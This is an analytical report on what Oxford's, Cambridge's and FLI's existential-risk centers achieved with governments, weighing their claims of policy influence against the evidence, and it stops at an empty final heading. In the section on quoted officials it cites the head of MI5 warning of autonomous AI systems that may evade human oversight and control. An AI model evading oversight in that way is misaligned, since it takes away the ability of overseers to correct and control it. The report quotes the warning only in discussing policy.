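# Agenda-setting and policy change: what existential-risk research centers achieved with governments

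## What are existential-risk centers, and how does setting an agenda differ from changing policy?

Existential-risk research centers are small organizations that study how humanity could go extinct or permanently lose its future, and how to prevent it. Three of the best known are the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which closed in 2024; the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge; and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in the United States. All three have tried to persuade governments to take these risks seriously.

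Agenda-setting means getting officials and legislators to treat a subject as one that needs their attention. Policy change means a new or altered law, rule, budget, institution or official procedure. A center can achieve a good deal of agenda-setting without any policy change. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk* is an impact case study, the document in which a UK university describes, for the national research assessment, a benefit its research had outside academia. It claims both achievements for CSER, saying that thanks to the center, governments and others have "increased their attention to, and introduced measures to reduce, existential risk."

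### Existential and global catastrophic risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Lost potential includes outcomes in which people survive but never recover, such as a permanent collapse of civilization. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large worldwide harm, whether or not humanity could recover. The Cambridge case study compares a plague as deadly as the Black Death, which would be terrible for everyone alive at the time, with a drastic derailing of civilization, which would also harm later generations.

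The centers do not all define existential risk the same way. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) includes the loss of long-term potential. The University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, a fundraising page, counts only threats to the existence of the whole species. The definition matters when measuring influence, because a health ministry that stockpiles vaccines is acting on a global catastrophic risk, perhaps without any official having thought about extinction.

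### The three centers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur whose gift of over £70 million was then the largest in Oxford's history. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a small portion of that gift paid for a few people for three years. Funds stayed short until after 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a bestseller on the dangers of AI far more capable than people. The foundation Open Philanthropy then granted FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. A large part of the second grant went unspent because Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had little capacity to process new hires and froze hiring altogether from 2020. The institute reached about 40 staff just before the pandemic and closed on 16 April 2024. It mostly did research, at first largely on the ethics of human enhancement.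 Sandberg, who worked there from 2006 and warns that his history is not unbiased, says its policy work grew in the years just before the pandemic.

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn announced the launch of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in November 2012, when it had neither premises nor long-term funding, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, published nine months later. Its first postdoctoral researchers arrived in September 2015, and the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* project ran from that October until September 2018. *Fundraising Success*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes, announced a grant from the Isaac Newton Trust for 2019 to 2024, with matching money from foundations and private donors. CSER's *About us* page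 gives an undated figure of fourteen for its full-time team.

CSER mixes research with advice more deliberately than FHI did. *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in Global Risk*, a guide for fellow researchers by Rios Rojas, Richards and colleagues (2024), calls policy impact an essential part of the work. They describe sending evidence to the House of Lords, helping the World Health Organization design a system for spotting emerging technologies, and sitting in on the drafting of a bill.

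The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, is a campaigning organization. The physicist Max Tegmark chairs its board, and Tallinn is also a member. Volunteers ran it at first, and Elon Musk provided seed money for its grants to academic research on AI safety. In 2021 a gift from the programmer Vitalik Buterin greatly increased its funding. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* lists revenue of $482,479 for 2020 and $549.5 million for 2021. FLI's *About us* page lists more than 20 staff, most of them in policy, outreach and grantmaking.

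The Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent $46.2 million in 2025, according to its *Financial Statements*. It granted $26.7 million of that to other charities and spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications, more than its entire payroll. The accounts record $45.2 million from the Lightcone Foundation, which was 99% of the year's revenue. FLI's executive director also sits on the foundation's board. FLI takes no money from governments or AI companies, according to its *Finances* page.

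Allan Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to set up a program on AI governance. It became the institute's largest team and left Oxford in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), which connects researchers with policymakers, worked alongside the university centers. In 2021 it published *Future Proof*, a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks that FHI and CSER researchers helped write. It also coached CSER staff who were preparing advice for the Cabinet Office, the department at the center of British government.

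People and money moved among all these centers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was FHI's administrator before he became CSER's founding executive director. FLI's 2015 grants included $1.8 million for FHI researchers, and an FLI fund later helped pay for CSER. So when two of the centers back the same proposal, their support may not be independent.

### How a subject reaches a government's agenda

Most political scientists who study agenda-setting start from John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon described three separate streams of activity. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem, perhaps after a disaster or a worsening statistic. In the policy stream, specialists develop and debate solutions, often years before anyone asks for one. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of minister and shifts in the public mood. The three streams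 occasionally meet, and Kingdon called such a moment a policy window. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis stress that these windows are often brief.

Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) argue that policy changes only when people are paying close attention to a problem and, at the same time, a viable solution exists and policymakers have both the motive and the opportunity to choose it. Attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can design a solution from scratch, so the solution has to be ready in advance. Even when one is ready, most windows of opportunity close before anyone uses them.

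A research center can work in the problem stream, by warning of risks, or in the policy stream, by preparing proposals, but it has little influence over the politics stream. For example, Sandberg writes that the COVID-19 pandemic made global risks far more salient to decision-makers, and *Future Proof* came out during it. In Kingdon's terms, the pandemic opened a policy window, and the report offered solutions to adopt while it was open.

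Kingdon also separated the governmental agenda, the list of subjects that officials are taking seriously, from the decision agenda, the much shorter list of subjects they are about to decide on. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) similarly separates the competing ideas on the agenda from the one that is adopted. It defines adoption as successful when a government selects one idea from the alternatives and formally makes it public policy.

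In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain why policy on most subjects barely moves for years and then changes suddenly. They argued that a legislature can deal with only a few subjects at a time, so it leaves the rest to small communities of specialists who share a view of their subject and have little reason to revise it. Policy changes when a different view of the subject spreads, or when outsiders find another committee, court or agency that will hear them. American civilian nuclear power was a leading case. A close circle of officials and companies promoted it for years as progress, until critics recast it as a danger and took their complaints to other institutions. Baumgartner and Jones called the pattern punctuated equilibrium. It makes it hard for a center that has worked for a decade without visible results to tell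 whether a sudden change will follow.

Carol Weiss studied how officials use research. Her first major study was a 1970s survey of mental-health policymakers, administrators and researchers, according to the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation's Impact*. In a 1977 article, she argued that officials "use research less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems", a line Conaway quotes with approval in *Carrie Conaway recommends*. Weiss called this the enlightenment function of research: studies change how officials think about a subject well before they change any decision, and often no one remembers which study did it.

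*The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) distinguishes seven meanings of "using research," one of which is enlightenment. In other senses of the term, an official may use research by citing a study to support a position he already holds, or by pointing to ongoing research as a reason to delay a decision.

If Weiss was right, a count of new laws will miss some real influence. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Fresh Insights on Measuring Research Use* quotes her as writing that some contributions may "not be visible to the naked eye." But a center that changed no policy can always use this idea to claim that it changed minds. A claim of enlightenment therefore needs its own evidence, such as a concept that officials have started using, with some trace of where they got it.

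### Six stages of influence

A scale of six stages makes it possible to compare claims of influence. Each stage has a simple test.

| Stage | Test |
|---|---|
| Access | Did officials or legislators hear from the center, in a meeting, a hearing or an advisory group? |
| Mention | Does an official document or speech name the center, its work or its idea? |
| Commitment | Has the government stated that it will do a particular thing? |
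| Adoption | Is there now a new or altered law, rule, budget, institution or official procedure? |
| Implementation | Have officials spent the money, filled the posts or carried out the procedure? |
| Effect | Is the risk lower, or the country better prepared, than it would otherwise have been? |

Access and mention belong to agenda-setting, and policy change begins with adoption. A commitment, which is a promise of change, falls between the two. The scale is a way to grade evidence, not a theory of how governments work, because policies do not always pass through the stages in order. A government can, for example, adopt an idea without ever naming its source. The scale also does not show whether a center deserves credit for a policy, since a government may adopt exactly what the center proposed for unrelated reasons.

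Many things can stop a recommendation from becoming policy. Suppose a center proposes that the government publish a yearly review of extreme risks, with a named minister accountable to parliament for it. A committee invites the center's director to testify. The center has gained access, but the proposal may go no further if the committee turns to flooding the following week.

Suppose instead that the committee's report endorses the review. This is still only a mention, because the committee cannot bind ministers, and the government may reply that its existing risk register already covers the subject. After a bad epidemic, a minister then promises the first review by spring. This is a commitment, but the government may drop it after a reshuffle or an election.

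If the government keeps its promise and sets up a formal procedure, it has adopted the recommendation, though perhaps in a narrower form. For example, a review that covers only risks likely to occur within two years would leave out the rare, severe events the center had in mind. Implementation can fail less visibly. Two civil servants might be given the review on top of their other duties, publish the first one late, repeat it with new dates the second time, and never write a third.

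Even a competent review delivered on time has no effect unless a department changes a plan or budget because of it. If the health ministry does buy protective equipment in response, the effect is still hard to prove. Catastrophes on this scale are so rare that ten years without one are almost no evidence that the review helped. Evaluators therefore have to rely on signs of preparedness, such as stocks, trained staff and exercises.

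CSER researchers helped to draft a bill on the welfare of future generations. Rios Rojas and colleagues report that it passed the House of Lords but ran out of parliamentary time before the House of Commons could pass it, so it was not adopted. They add that it stimulated discussion in Parliament, which is a result at the mention stage.

### Why the distinction matters

Funders have the most direct interest in this distinction. In their guide for researchers, Rios Rojas and colleagues write that funders and research councils increasingly look for impact, but that success in policy work is "difficult to track or credit." A center under both pressures has good reason to report meetings and citations, which are easy to count. Whether that should worry a donor depends on the donor's goal. Someone who hopes to open up a neglected subject may reasonably pay for attention alone, but someone who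 wants a country to be better prepared for a pandemic needs to know whether the government adopted a policy and what happened afterward.

The later stages demand more from officials. A minister can mention extreme risks in a speech with almost no effort, while a standing review takes staff, money and room in a crowded timetable. For this reason, the CSER guide advises researchers who ask for more resources to name other areas that could receive less.

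Critics of the centers and their allies also need to distinguish setting an agenda from changing policy. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning that AI could end humanity. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that some AI enthusiasts saw a coordinated plot to bring in regulation favorable to the biggest companies, promoted by some in effective altruism, a movement, which FHI's Toby Ord helped found, for doing good by calculation. To support that charge, a critic has to find the network's proposals in the text of a rule and show who gains from them. Proof that the network can publicize a resignation shows only agenda-setting. Other critics object to the agenda itself because they think talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already does. Speeches and headlines are the right evidence for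 their complaint, whether or not a law followed.

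## What do the centers say they achieved, and what proof do they give?

CSER's claims are easier to check than those of FHI or FLI because they appear in an impact case study, in which a British university must list its evidence. The University of Cambridge submitted the study to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national assessment that helps determine how much public research money each university receives. The four-page study ends with a list of twelve sources, labelled E1 to E12. FHI and FLI have described their policy work in their own reports, where they were not required to list evidence.

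### What a case study is worth

Panels of academics and people who use research in their work grade each case study from one star to four, based on its reach (how widely the benefit spread) and its significance (how much difference it made). In 2021 impact counted for 25% of a department's result, publications for 60% and the research environment for 15%. A department with the equivalent of fewer than 20 full-time researchers had to submit two case studies, so each counted for an eighth of its result. The results guide the distribution of about £2 billion a year. In England four-star work earns four times as much as three-star work, and anything lower earns nothing. The assessors publish results only for whole departments, so outsiders cannot tell what grade the CSER study received.

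The REF requires a university to show that its research made a distinct contribution, without which the impact would have been much smaller or would not have happened. The university does not have to estimate its share of the credit, and another university may claim the same impact. The suggested maximum for describing the impact is 750 words, and a department that wants a four-star rating has little reason to use many of them on other people's contributions.

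### The twelve sources

The last column of this table grades the proof given for each claim. A claim with weak proof may still be true.

| What Cambridge claims | Proof listed | Stage the proof supports |
|---|---|---|
| CSER influenced FLI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Global Challenges Foundation | E1, E2: letters from FLI's president and the Initiative's vice-chair; E3: two reports by CSER | None (these are not governments) |
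| CSER researchers created the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations | E4: letter from the group's coordinator | Access |
| CSER's work led to a campaign and a draft bill on future generations | E5: letter from Lord Bird, the group's co-chair | Mention |
| CSER had a significant influence on the European Commission's White Paper on AI | E6: copy of CSER's own advice | Access at most |
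| CSER researchers took part in policy meetings at Ditchley Park and Wilton Park | E7: web pages about the events | Access at most |
| CSER contributed to UN talks on autonomous and biological weapons | E8: final report of a UN meeting | Access |
| CSER inspired Finland's government to commission a report on existential risk | E9: letter from a professor at Tampere University | Mention |
| A workshop that CSER's chair co-organized partly informed a papal encyclical | E10: the encyclical | Mention of the subject, not of CSER |
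| The *Malicious Use* report influenced policy discussions on AI and security | E11: two official reports that cite it | Mention |
| The *Malicious Use* report changed how OpenAI publishes | E12: letter from a program lead at the Partnership on AI | None (OpenAI is a company) |

None of this proof shows that a government committed to a policy, let alone adopted one. Yet Cambridge credits CSER with measures that governments have introduced, and the study never names one. The closest candidates are the Finnish report and the British government's review of the economics of biodiversity, which CSER's chair, the economist Partha Dasgupta, was leading at the time. Both are studies that a government may or may not act on. A shorter version on the University of Cambridge's website repeats the claim about measures but leaves out all twelve sources.

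### Testimonials

Half of the sources are testimonials, and the published study contains only brief extracts from them. The strength of a testimonial as evidence depends on what its writer could know and how close the writer was to CSER.

Lord Bird's letter is probably the best of the six. Bird, who founded the magazine *The Big Issue*, led the campaign for the Future Generations Bill. According to Cambridge, he confirmed that without CSER's work he would not have started the campaign and the draft bill would not exist. A politician usually knows best why he took up a cause, and Bird gave CSER credit he could have kept for himself. But he was not a detached witness, because he co-chaired the parliamentary group whose secretariat CSER had hosted. People who agree to write testimonials also tend to be generous.

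The bill was also Bird's own and committed no minister to anything. CSER's staff were not always careful about this. *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk* (Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes, 2021) described the bill under the heading "Creating a UK Government Bill," but in British usage a government bill is one that ministers introduce. When Rios Rojas and colleagues revised the guide for a book in 2024, they called Bird's bill a parliamentary bill.

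CSER researchers had contributed to a collaboration between the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, and a biosecurity program at St Catharine's College, Cambridge. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, wrote as the Initiative's vice-chair and praised the collaboration for increasing both partners' influence on biosecurity policy. But in a report to its management board, CSER (2019) listed Browne as a visiting researcher who would spend about a day a week at the center, and said he was involved with the St Catharine's program. He therefore had ties to CSER and to both partners. His judgment may still be right, but the case study identifies him only by his role at the Initiative and his former office, so an assessor could easily have taken him for an outsider.

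FLI's president had a similar connection. He vouched for CSER's influence on FLI, and CSER's co-founder Tallinn sits on his board.

### Submissions and meetings

The gap between claim and proof is widest for the European Commission's 2020 White Paper, which set out options for regulating AI. Cambridge claims "a significant influence" on it through two written submissions and extensive discussions with the Commission's High-Level Expert Group. The proof is a copy of CSER's advice, which shows what CSER told the Commission but not whether any official read it or changed the White Paper because of it.

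Better evidence would be a record of what the Commission planned beforehand and a passage in the final text that moved toward CSER's position. Even then, other groups might have asked for the same change. Cambridge also gives no dates for the submissions, which matters because the Commission invited comments after it published the White Paper, and those comments cannot have shaped it.

CSER had made a similar claim to its board in 2019. Two of its researchers, Haydn Belfield and Shahar Avin, had commented on the expert group's draft ethics guidelines for AI. CSER said in its board report that their advice had "helped influence the EU's Ethics Guidelines, affecting behaviour across Europe." The draft and final guidelines are both public, so CSER could have pointed to a sentence that changed, but it did not.

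One claim in that board report has better support. CSER and FHI researchers sent advice on the governance of AI to a UN panel on digital cooperation. The panel received more than 150 submissions and chose theirs as one of five to highlight at an online town hall. This shows that the panel read the advice and thought it worth discussing, but not that the panel followed it. Cambridge left this out of the case study but kept the White Paper in.

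The claims about meetings grew between the two documents. In 2019 CSER told its board that its researchers had attended UN talks on weapons and conferences on deterrence at Ditchley Park and on biological threats at Wilton Park, two English country houses that host policy events. The University of Cambridge study cited attendance at the two conferences as an example of how CSER had "put the topic of existential risk on the agenda of high-level policy meetings," and called attendance at the UN talks "contributions." The invitations show that the organizers valued CSER's expertise, but they had presumably chosen deterrence and biological threats as subjects before they drew up the guest list. A web page about an event also cannot show what a guest said there or whether anyone took it up.

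It is unclear whether the work on the encyclical belonged to CSER at all. Dasgupta co-organized a workshop with the Pontifical Academy of Sciences in May 2014, then spoke to Pope Francis and encouraged him to include climate change in his speeches. The Vatican published a report in April 2015 with Dasgupta as one of four corresponding authors. Cambridge says the report partly informed *Laudato si'*, the Pope's letter on the environment, which followed a month later. Dasgupta's access was impressive for one economist, but he had been a professor at Cambridge since 1992, and the encyclical came out before CSER's first postdoctoral researchers arrived, so it is hard to see what the center added. The only proof listed is the text of *Laudato si'*, which shows that the Pope cared about climate change but not who persuaded him.

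### Who founded the parliamentary group?

Cambridge presents the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations as one of the most tangible results of CSER's policy work. CSER has given several accounts of where the group came from.

- In its first announcement, CSER (2017) said that it had "supported the formation" of the group. It traced the idea to a research project by Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan of the Cambridge Future of Sentience Society, which CSER had helped to set up a year earlier. The same announcement also describes the group as "founded by parliamentarians."
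- Reporting on the launch in Parliament, CSER (2018) said that Cambridge students had created the group in October 2017 and were running its secretariat, which CSER hosted.
- In the 2019 board report, CSER said that students had set it up and that CSER researchers had mentored them.
- In the 2021 case study, the University of Cambridge said that CSER researchers had created it, together with MPs and peers.
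- In 2024 Rios Rojas and colleagues quoted the case study's claim and then, two pages later, wrote that the group "began as a student initiative."

Only the document written for assessors leaves out the students as founders. The students and the center did overlap, though. Jones was a doctoral student and a CSER research affiliate at the time, and she joined the staff in October 2019. CSER researchers supervised the students' paper, and CSER co-founder Martin Rees became one of the group's officers. The coordinator may well be right that the group "would not exist" without CSER's research, but that doesn't mean CSER created it. The same could be true of the students, or of Daniel Zeichner, the MP who agreed to be the first chair.

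The case study also simplifies the order of events. Cambridge writes that a 2018 paper by Jones and her co-authors recommended such a group and that CSER researchers then created one based on that recommendation. But the group already existed in October 2017. The students had probably reached their conclusion before the journal published it, so the research may still have come first. More strangely, Cambridge did not include the paper among the six publications it listed as the research behind the impact.

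All-party groups are informal and have no official powers, so this one was not a new institution of government. Starting one takes a standard form and the signatures of ten MPs, according to the 2021 guide by Rios Rojas and colleagues. This group began with 18 members. It held five events on managing technological risks, where CSER researchers spoke, and it advised civil servants at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. It gave CSER a regular way to reach legislators, which is good evidence of access.

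### The Finnish report

Finland's foreign ministry backed the 2017 report *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance*. Cambridge credits CSER with "inspiring the Finnish government to commission" it. Sandberg also includes the report in his history of FHI, but he says it came out of a workshop. By his account, the Global Priorities Project, a joint effort of FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, organized the workshop with the ministry, and FHI joined in. He does not mention CSER, and he describes the ministry as a co-organizer rather than as having commissioned the report.

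Both accounts could be true, since someone at CSER may have interested the ministry in the subject before others did the work. But the author list does little to support CSER's account. Of the six people on it, only Belfield appears among CSER's staff in the case study, and his job there began in January 2017. The report's file is dated 23 January 2017, so he can hardly have done much of the work as a CSER employee.

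The remaining evidence is the letter from the professor at Tampere, but a ministry official would have been a better witness to the ministry's reasons, unless the professor was involved in the decision. CSER listed a former foreign-policy adviser to Finland's president as a visitor, but in 2019, two years after the report. On this evidence, a ministry put its name on a report on existential risk, which counts as a mention of the subject. FHI's share of the credit is better documented.

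### The *Malicious Use* report and OpenAI

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) surveys how criminals, states and propagandists might use AI and recommends ways to prevent this. One recommendation was that AI researchers think harder about misuse before they publish and, in some cases, assess the risks first. The report had 26 authors and grew out of a 2017 workshop. Cambridge says that CSER and FHI organized the workshop together, while Sandberg writes that FHI organized it.

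In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write plausible text, and withheld the largest version because people might misuse it. OpenAI released smaller versions in stages and the full one that November. Cambridge writes that OpenAI had started to implement the report's new norm and delayed publication "in accordance with the CSER recommendation." From this and the debate that followed, the study's summary concludes that CSER changed international norms on publishing AI research.

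The main difficulty is that OpenAI's own staff helped write the recommendation. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei were at OpenAI when they co-wrote the report. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, was at FHI when it came out and joined OpenAI later in 2018. The workshop and the writing may have persuaded people at OpenAI, who then persuaded their colleagues. Or they may already have been worried about misuse and would have done what the report recommended anyway. In that case the report mainly recorded OpenAI's thinking, although a published norm may still have made the decision easier to defend.

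Only someone at OpenAI could confirm why it made its decision, but Cambridge instead listed a letter from a program lead at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies and research groups. The program lead could confirm that CSER staff had worked with the Partnership on a later report about publication norms, and perhaps that OpenAI's decision had started a wide debate, but had no obvious way of knowing the reasons for the decision. Sandberg had as much reason to claim credit for FHI, but he does not mention the episode.

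"The CSER recommendation" also gives CSER generous credit for a report with so many authors from elsewhere. The case study calls the report collaborative and names FHI as its co-author, but it doesn't mention that people from OpenAI were among the writers, the fact readers most need to judge the claim.

The evidence for the report's standing with governments is stronger. Cambridge supplied copies of two official reports that cite it, one from a House of Lords committee and one from a program led by two American agencies. Anyone can check these citations, though a citation can mean very little. The study also mentions praise from a British minister and the commander of the Australian Defence College, but lists no document to support this.

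### How FHI and FLI describe their policy work

Sandberg wrote his history as FHI was closing, when the institute had no assessment to pass or grant to win, so he probably had less reason to claim credit than a center writing a REF submission. He warns that the history is neither complete nor unbiased. He concedes that his list of research topics "may look like claiming credit," and says that for many of them FHI's associates elsewhere did "the lion's share of field building."

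He is less cautious about policy than about academic work. He writes that Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) "has influenced policy in the United Kingdom and at the UN," but doesn't name a policy that it changed. The details he gives are mainly about access. Eight FHI researchers were invited to present to the British Parliament, Ord advised the UN Secretary-General's office, and several junior researchers worked in government on secondment. He also mentions friendly references in ministers' speeches, though his footnotes cite FHI's own publications rather than the speeches. A chapter on where FHI failed covers university politics and the strains of growth but doesn't mention any proposal that a government rejected, so readers cannot tell how often FHI's advice succeeded.

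In the Future of Life Institute's *Annual Report 2024*, Max Tegmark and the executive director, Anthony Aguirre, write that FLI "helped shape" the European Union's AI Act. The policy chapter does not specify which part of the Act FLI shaped. It describes a website for exploring the law and a newsletter about it. These services may be useful to people affected by the Act, but they are not evidence that FLI influenced its text.

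Elsewhere the chapter relies on the order of events as evidence. FLI published recommendations before the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the summit ended with a declaration signed by 27 states and the European Union. Nothing in the chapter indicates whether the declaration contains anything FLI recommended. CSER's 2019 board report has a similar passage about a CSER researcher's report on how newspapers rank business schools. Four days after it was published, the *Financial Times* announced a complete review of its ranking method. That interval is short enough that the newspaper may already have been planning the review.

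The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reports a defeat, which the Cambridge study never does. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI that was the focus of FLI's American work that year. FLI's staff took comfort from the broad coalition behind the bill and predicted that similar efforts would eventually succeed. Still, admitting that a major campaign failed makes the rest of FLI's account somewhat easier to trust.

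### Why centers claim too much and too little

CSER depended on grants that ran for a few years at a time, so it had to persuade funders as well as assessors. It posted a public version of its 2019 board report on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers include donors to this kind of work. A center that admitted it did not know whether its meetings had mattered would be competing for money with others that claimed to have shaped a law. Exaggerating is also unlikely to cause a center much trouble, since few officials will correct a center that overstates its influence on them.

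Centers can claim achievements more easily when they define impact loosely. In their 2021 guide, Rios Rojas and colleagues describe indicators of policy impact that range from gaining new skills to creating a bill in Parliament. Their examples of achievements include "Establishing a UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation," a government advisory body. Two years earlier, CSER had told its board only that its researchers advised the body. The guide does not explain what part CSER played in establishing it.

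Meetings with officials are worth recording, because a center that never meets an official is unlikely to influence one. But listing meetings as impact without showing what resulted is a problem. If funders reward the number of meetings, centers will hold more of them, whether or not they influence policy.

But some influence leaves no public trace, and an honest center may have to leave it out. The CSER guide warns that a conversation can improve an official's understanding without any "direct, traceable outcome." Some of CSER's workshops on biological weapons took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Civil servants have to look impartial, and ministers prefer to present a policy as their own, so neither has much reason to say publicly that an outside group changed their minds. The guide lists a Cabinet Office assessment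 of emerging threats among the things CSER's advice fed into, but Cambridge did not mention the assessment in the case study. If the advice changed the assessment, the proof may be in a document that the government will not release.

So the list of public claims could include undeserved credit and omit real influence. CSER's staff admit that credit is hard to establish. In their guide, they advise researchers to collect better evidence by asking their contact in government for the "action notes," a list of what officials agreed to do after a meeting, and by considering what would have happened without the researchers' involvement. The twelve sources include no action notes.

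Even unusually good evidence can leave it unclear how much someone influenced policy. In March 2021 Sam Hilton, whom the parliamentary group had hired as a coordinator two years before, received a letter from Britain's National Security Adviser thanking him for his help with the Integrated Review, the government's new strategy for security and foreign policy. In the published review, the government committed to "review our approach to risk assessment," which Hilton had been urging for months in a policy paper and in talks with politicians and civil servants. This was more evidence than Cambridge could show for the White Paper, but Hilton still wrote that it was "hard to know how much my input changed government policy."

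## What do mentions in official documents show?

Most of the evidence that the centers influenced governments shows only that they were mentioned, which is the second of the six stages. Some mentions are much stronger evidence than others. A committee might name a center because it agrees with the center, needs an example of something else, or thinks the center's fears are exaggerated. All three look the same in a list of citations, so someone has to read the passage to tell them apart.

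| Kind of mention | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Footnote | Someone working on the document knew of the publication | Whether it changed anything in the text |
| Quotation | An official thought the words, or the speaker's authority, would help | Whether the official already held that view |
| Credit to a witness or contributor | The center gave evidence or helped with the work | Whether officials took the advice |
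| Use of the concept | Officials find the idea useful | Where they got it |
| Rejection | Officials knew of the claim and thought it worth answering | Whether they will change their minds |

A mention amounts to a policy change only when the document is itself a law, a budget or a formal procedure.

### Three kinds of mention in one report

People from CSER, FHI and OpenAI helped to write the *Malicious Use* report. The University of Cambridge listed the report's citation in the House of Lords' *AI in the UK* (2018) as proof of CSER's influence. *AI in the UK* does cite the report, in footnote 9, but the citation has nothing to do with existential risk.

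The Lords committee opened its report with an imagined day in the life of someone surrounded by AI. That person gets an email, apparently from their partner, asking for their bank login. They decide it is probably fake, but wonder how the spammers copied the partner's writing style so well. In footnote 9, attached to this email, the committee explains that 26 experts had warned of mass "spear phishing," in which criminals use AI to write fraudulent emails tailored to each victim. The neighboring footnotes are about legal software and AI that helps to analyze X-rays.

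The dates also make it unlikely that the *Malicious Use* report had much effect on the committee. *Malicious Use* came out in February 2018. The footnote gives 1 March as the access date, and the Lords ordered the committee's report to be printed on 13 March. By then the committee had existed for more than eight months, and it had probably settled most of its conclusions before anyone there could read the published version.

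However, FHI had already sent the committee written evidence. In a chapter on the risks of AI, the committee credited that evidence with the same point about spear phishing, which is that it normally takes a lot of human work, and AI could automate it and let criminals attack many more people. This credit is better evidence than the footnote because it shows that FHI took part in the inquiry and that the committee used what FHI sent.

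The House of Lords committee also described its visit to Cambridge in November 2017. Researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a sister institute of CSER, told the peers that AI researchers are often naive about how others could use their work. They suggested not publishing the very small share of research, around 1%, that has a high risk of misuse. The committee put this to Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute, who preferred guidelines to firm rules. Chris Hankin, a security specialist at Imperial College, agreed.

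The committee then recommended that universities and research councils require applicants to explain, before any AI research is funded, how others might misuse it and how they would prevent that. It did not recommend withholding any research. So the peers agreed with the Cambridge researchers about the problem but chose a milder remedy. This paragraph of the report shows more influence than footnote 9 does, but a search for CSER's name would miss it.

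Some of the *Malicious Use* authors later told the journal JUnQ that their work "was featured in" the committee's report. Cambridge more accurately said that the report "cited" it.

The committee was dismissive of the subject that made FHI famous, machines far more intelligent than people. It had discussed such machines, but wrote that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality" and believed that the real risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature." It also defined "artificial intelligence" in its report as systems built for particular tasks, partly because there had been "little to no progress" toward a machine with the full range of human abilities. It cited written evidence from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge for that judgment.

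The peers had clearly come across the idea of superintelligence, the subject of Bostrom's bestseller four years earlier, and had decided that it did not need their attention. That is close to the opposite of agenda-setting, yet Cambridge submitted this document in a case study about influence on existential-risk policy. The document is decent evidence that AI misuse was on the committee's agenda. The committee also urged the government to help convene a global summit on norms for AI, so it wanted international cooperation even though it had set superintelligence aside.

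The other citation Cambridge listed is in footnote 3 of *AI: Using Standards to Mitigate Risks*, a report by the Public-Private Analytic Exchange Program, which the US Department of Homeland Security and the Defense Intelligence Agency lead. In the main text of the case study, Cambridge attributed the citation to "US Government Departments." But a report by a public-private partnership does not have the authority of a department's own policy, and a footnote in one is even weaker evidence of the department's views.

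### Whose words officials quote

The House of Lords Library wrote a briefing for peers on a question about how the government was keeping advanced AI safe and controllable. The question quoted the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, who had warned of "autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control."

FHI took up this worry early. According to Sandberg, it hired two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, when few academics worked on the subject. But the peer who asked the question quoted the head of MI5. That may be better for setting an agenda than quoting Bostrom, because politicians who are skeptical of philosophers may still listen to MI5. It is much weaker evidence of FHI's influence, though, because the head of MI5 might have got the idea from people FHI had influenced, from AI companies or from his own analysts. The quotation alone can't show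 which.

Even explicit praise may have little to do with a center's main concern. In its 2018 report, the House of Lords committee wrote that Luke Muehlhauser had "argued convincingly" that some histories exaggerate the early hype about AI. Muehlhauser worked at Open Philanthropy, which was then funding FHI, and his essay was part of the foundation's work on the risks of advanced AI. The committee cited the essay in a footnote about predictions from the 1960s. A researcher counting favorable references to people in the centers' network would include this one, though it is not evidence of how the committee saw existential risk.

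### When a center helps to write the document

The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council (ISC), which represents scientific organizations, have worked with CSER as well as citing it. In 2023 they published a briefing note on hazards with catastrophic or existential potential, working with CSER and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which advises on UN policy. A later review for UNDRR and ISC, prepared with the same two partners, names Charlotte Hammer and Sonja Amadae of CSER among its contributors.

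A center that helps write a document has far more opportunity to influence it than one that appears in a footnote. But the center's involvement makes the document weaker evidence that UN officials came to care about existential risk on their own. If CSER later pointed to the phrase "existential risk" in a UN document that its own staff had worked on, it would partly be citing itself. The more useful evidence is that UNDRR and ISC chose to work with CSER and continued after the first briefing note.

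### A concept in American law

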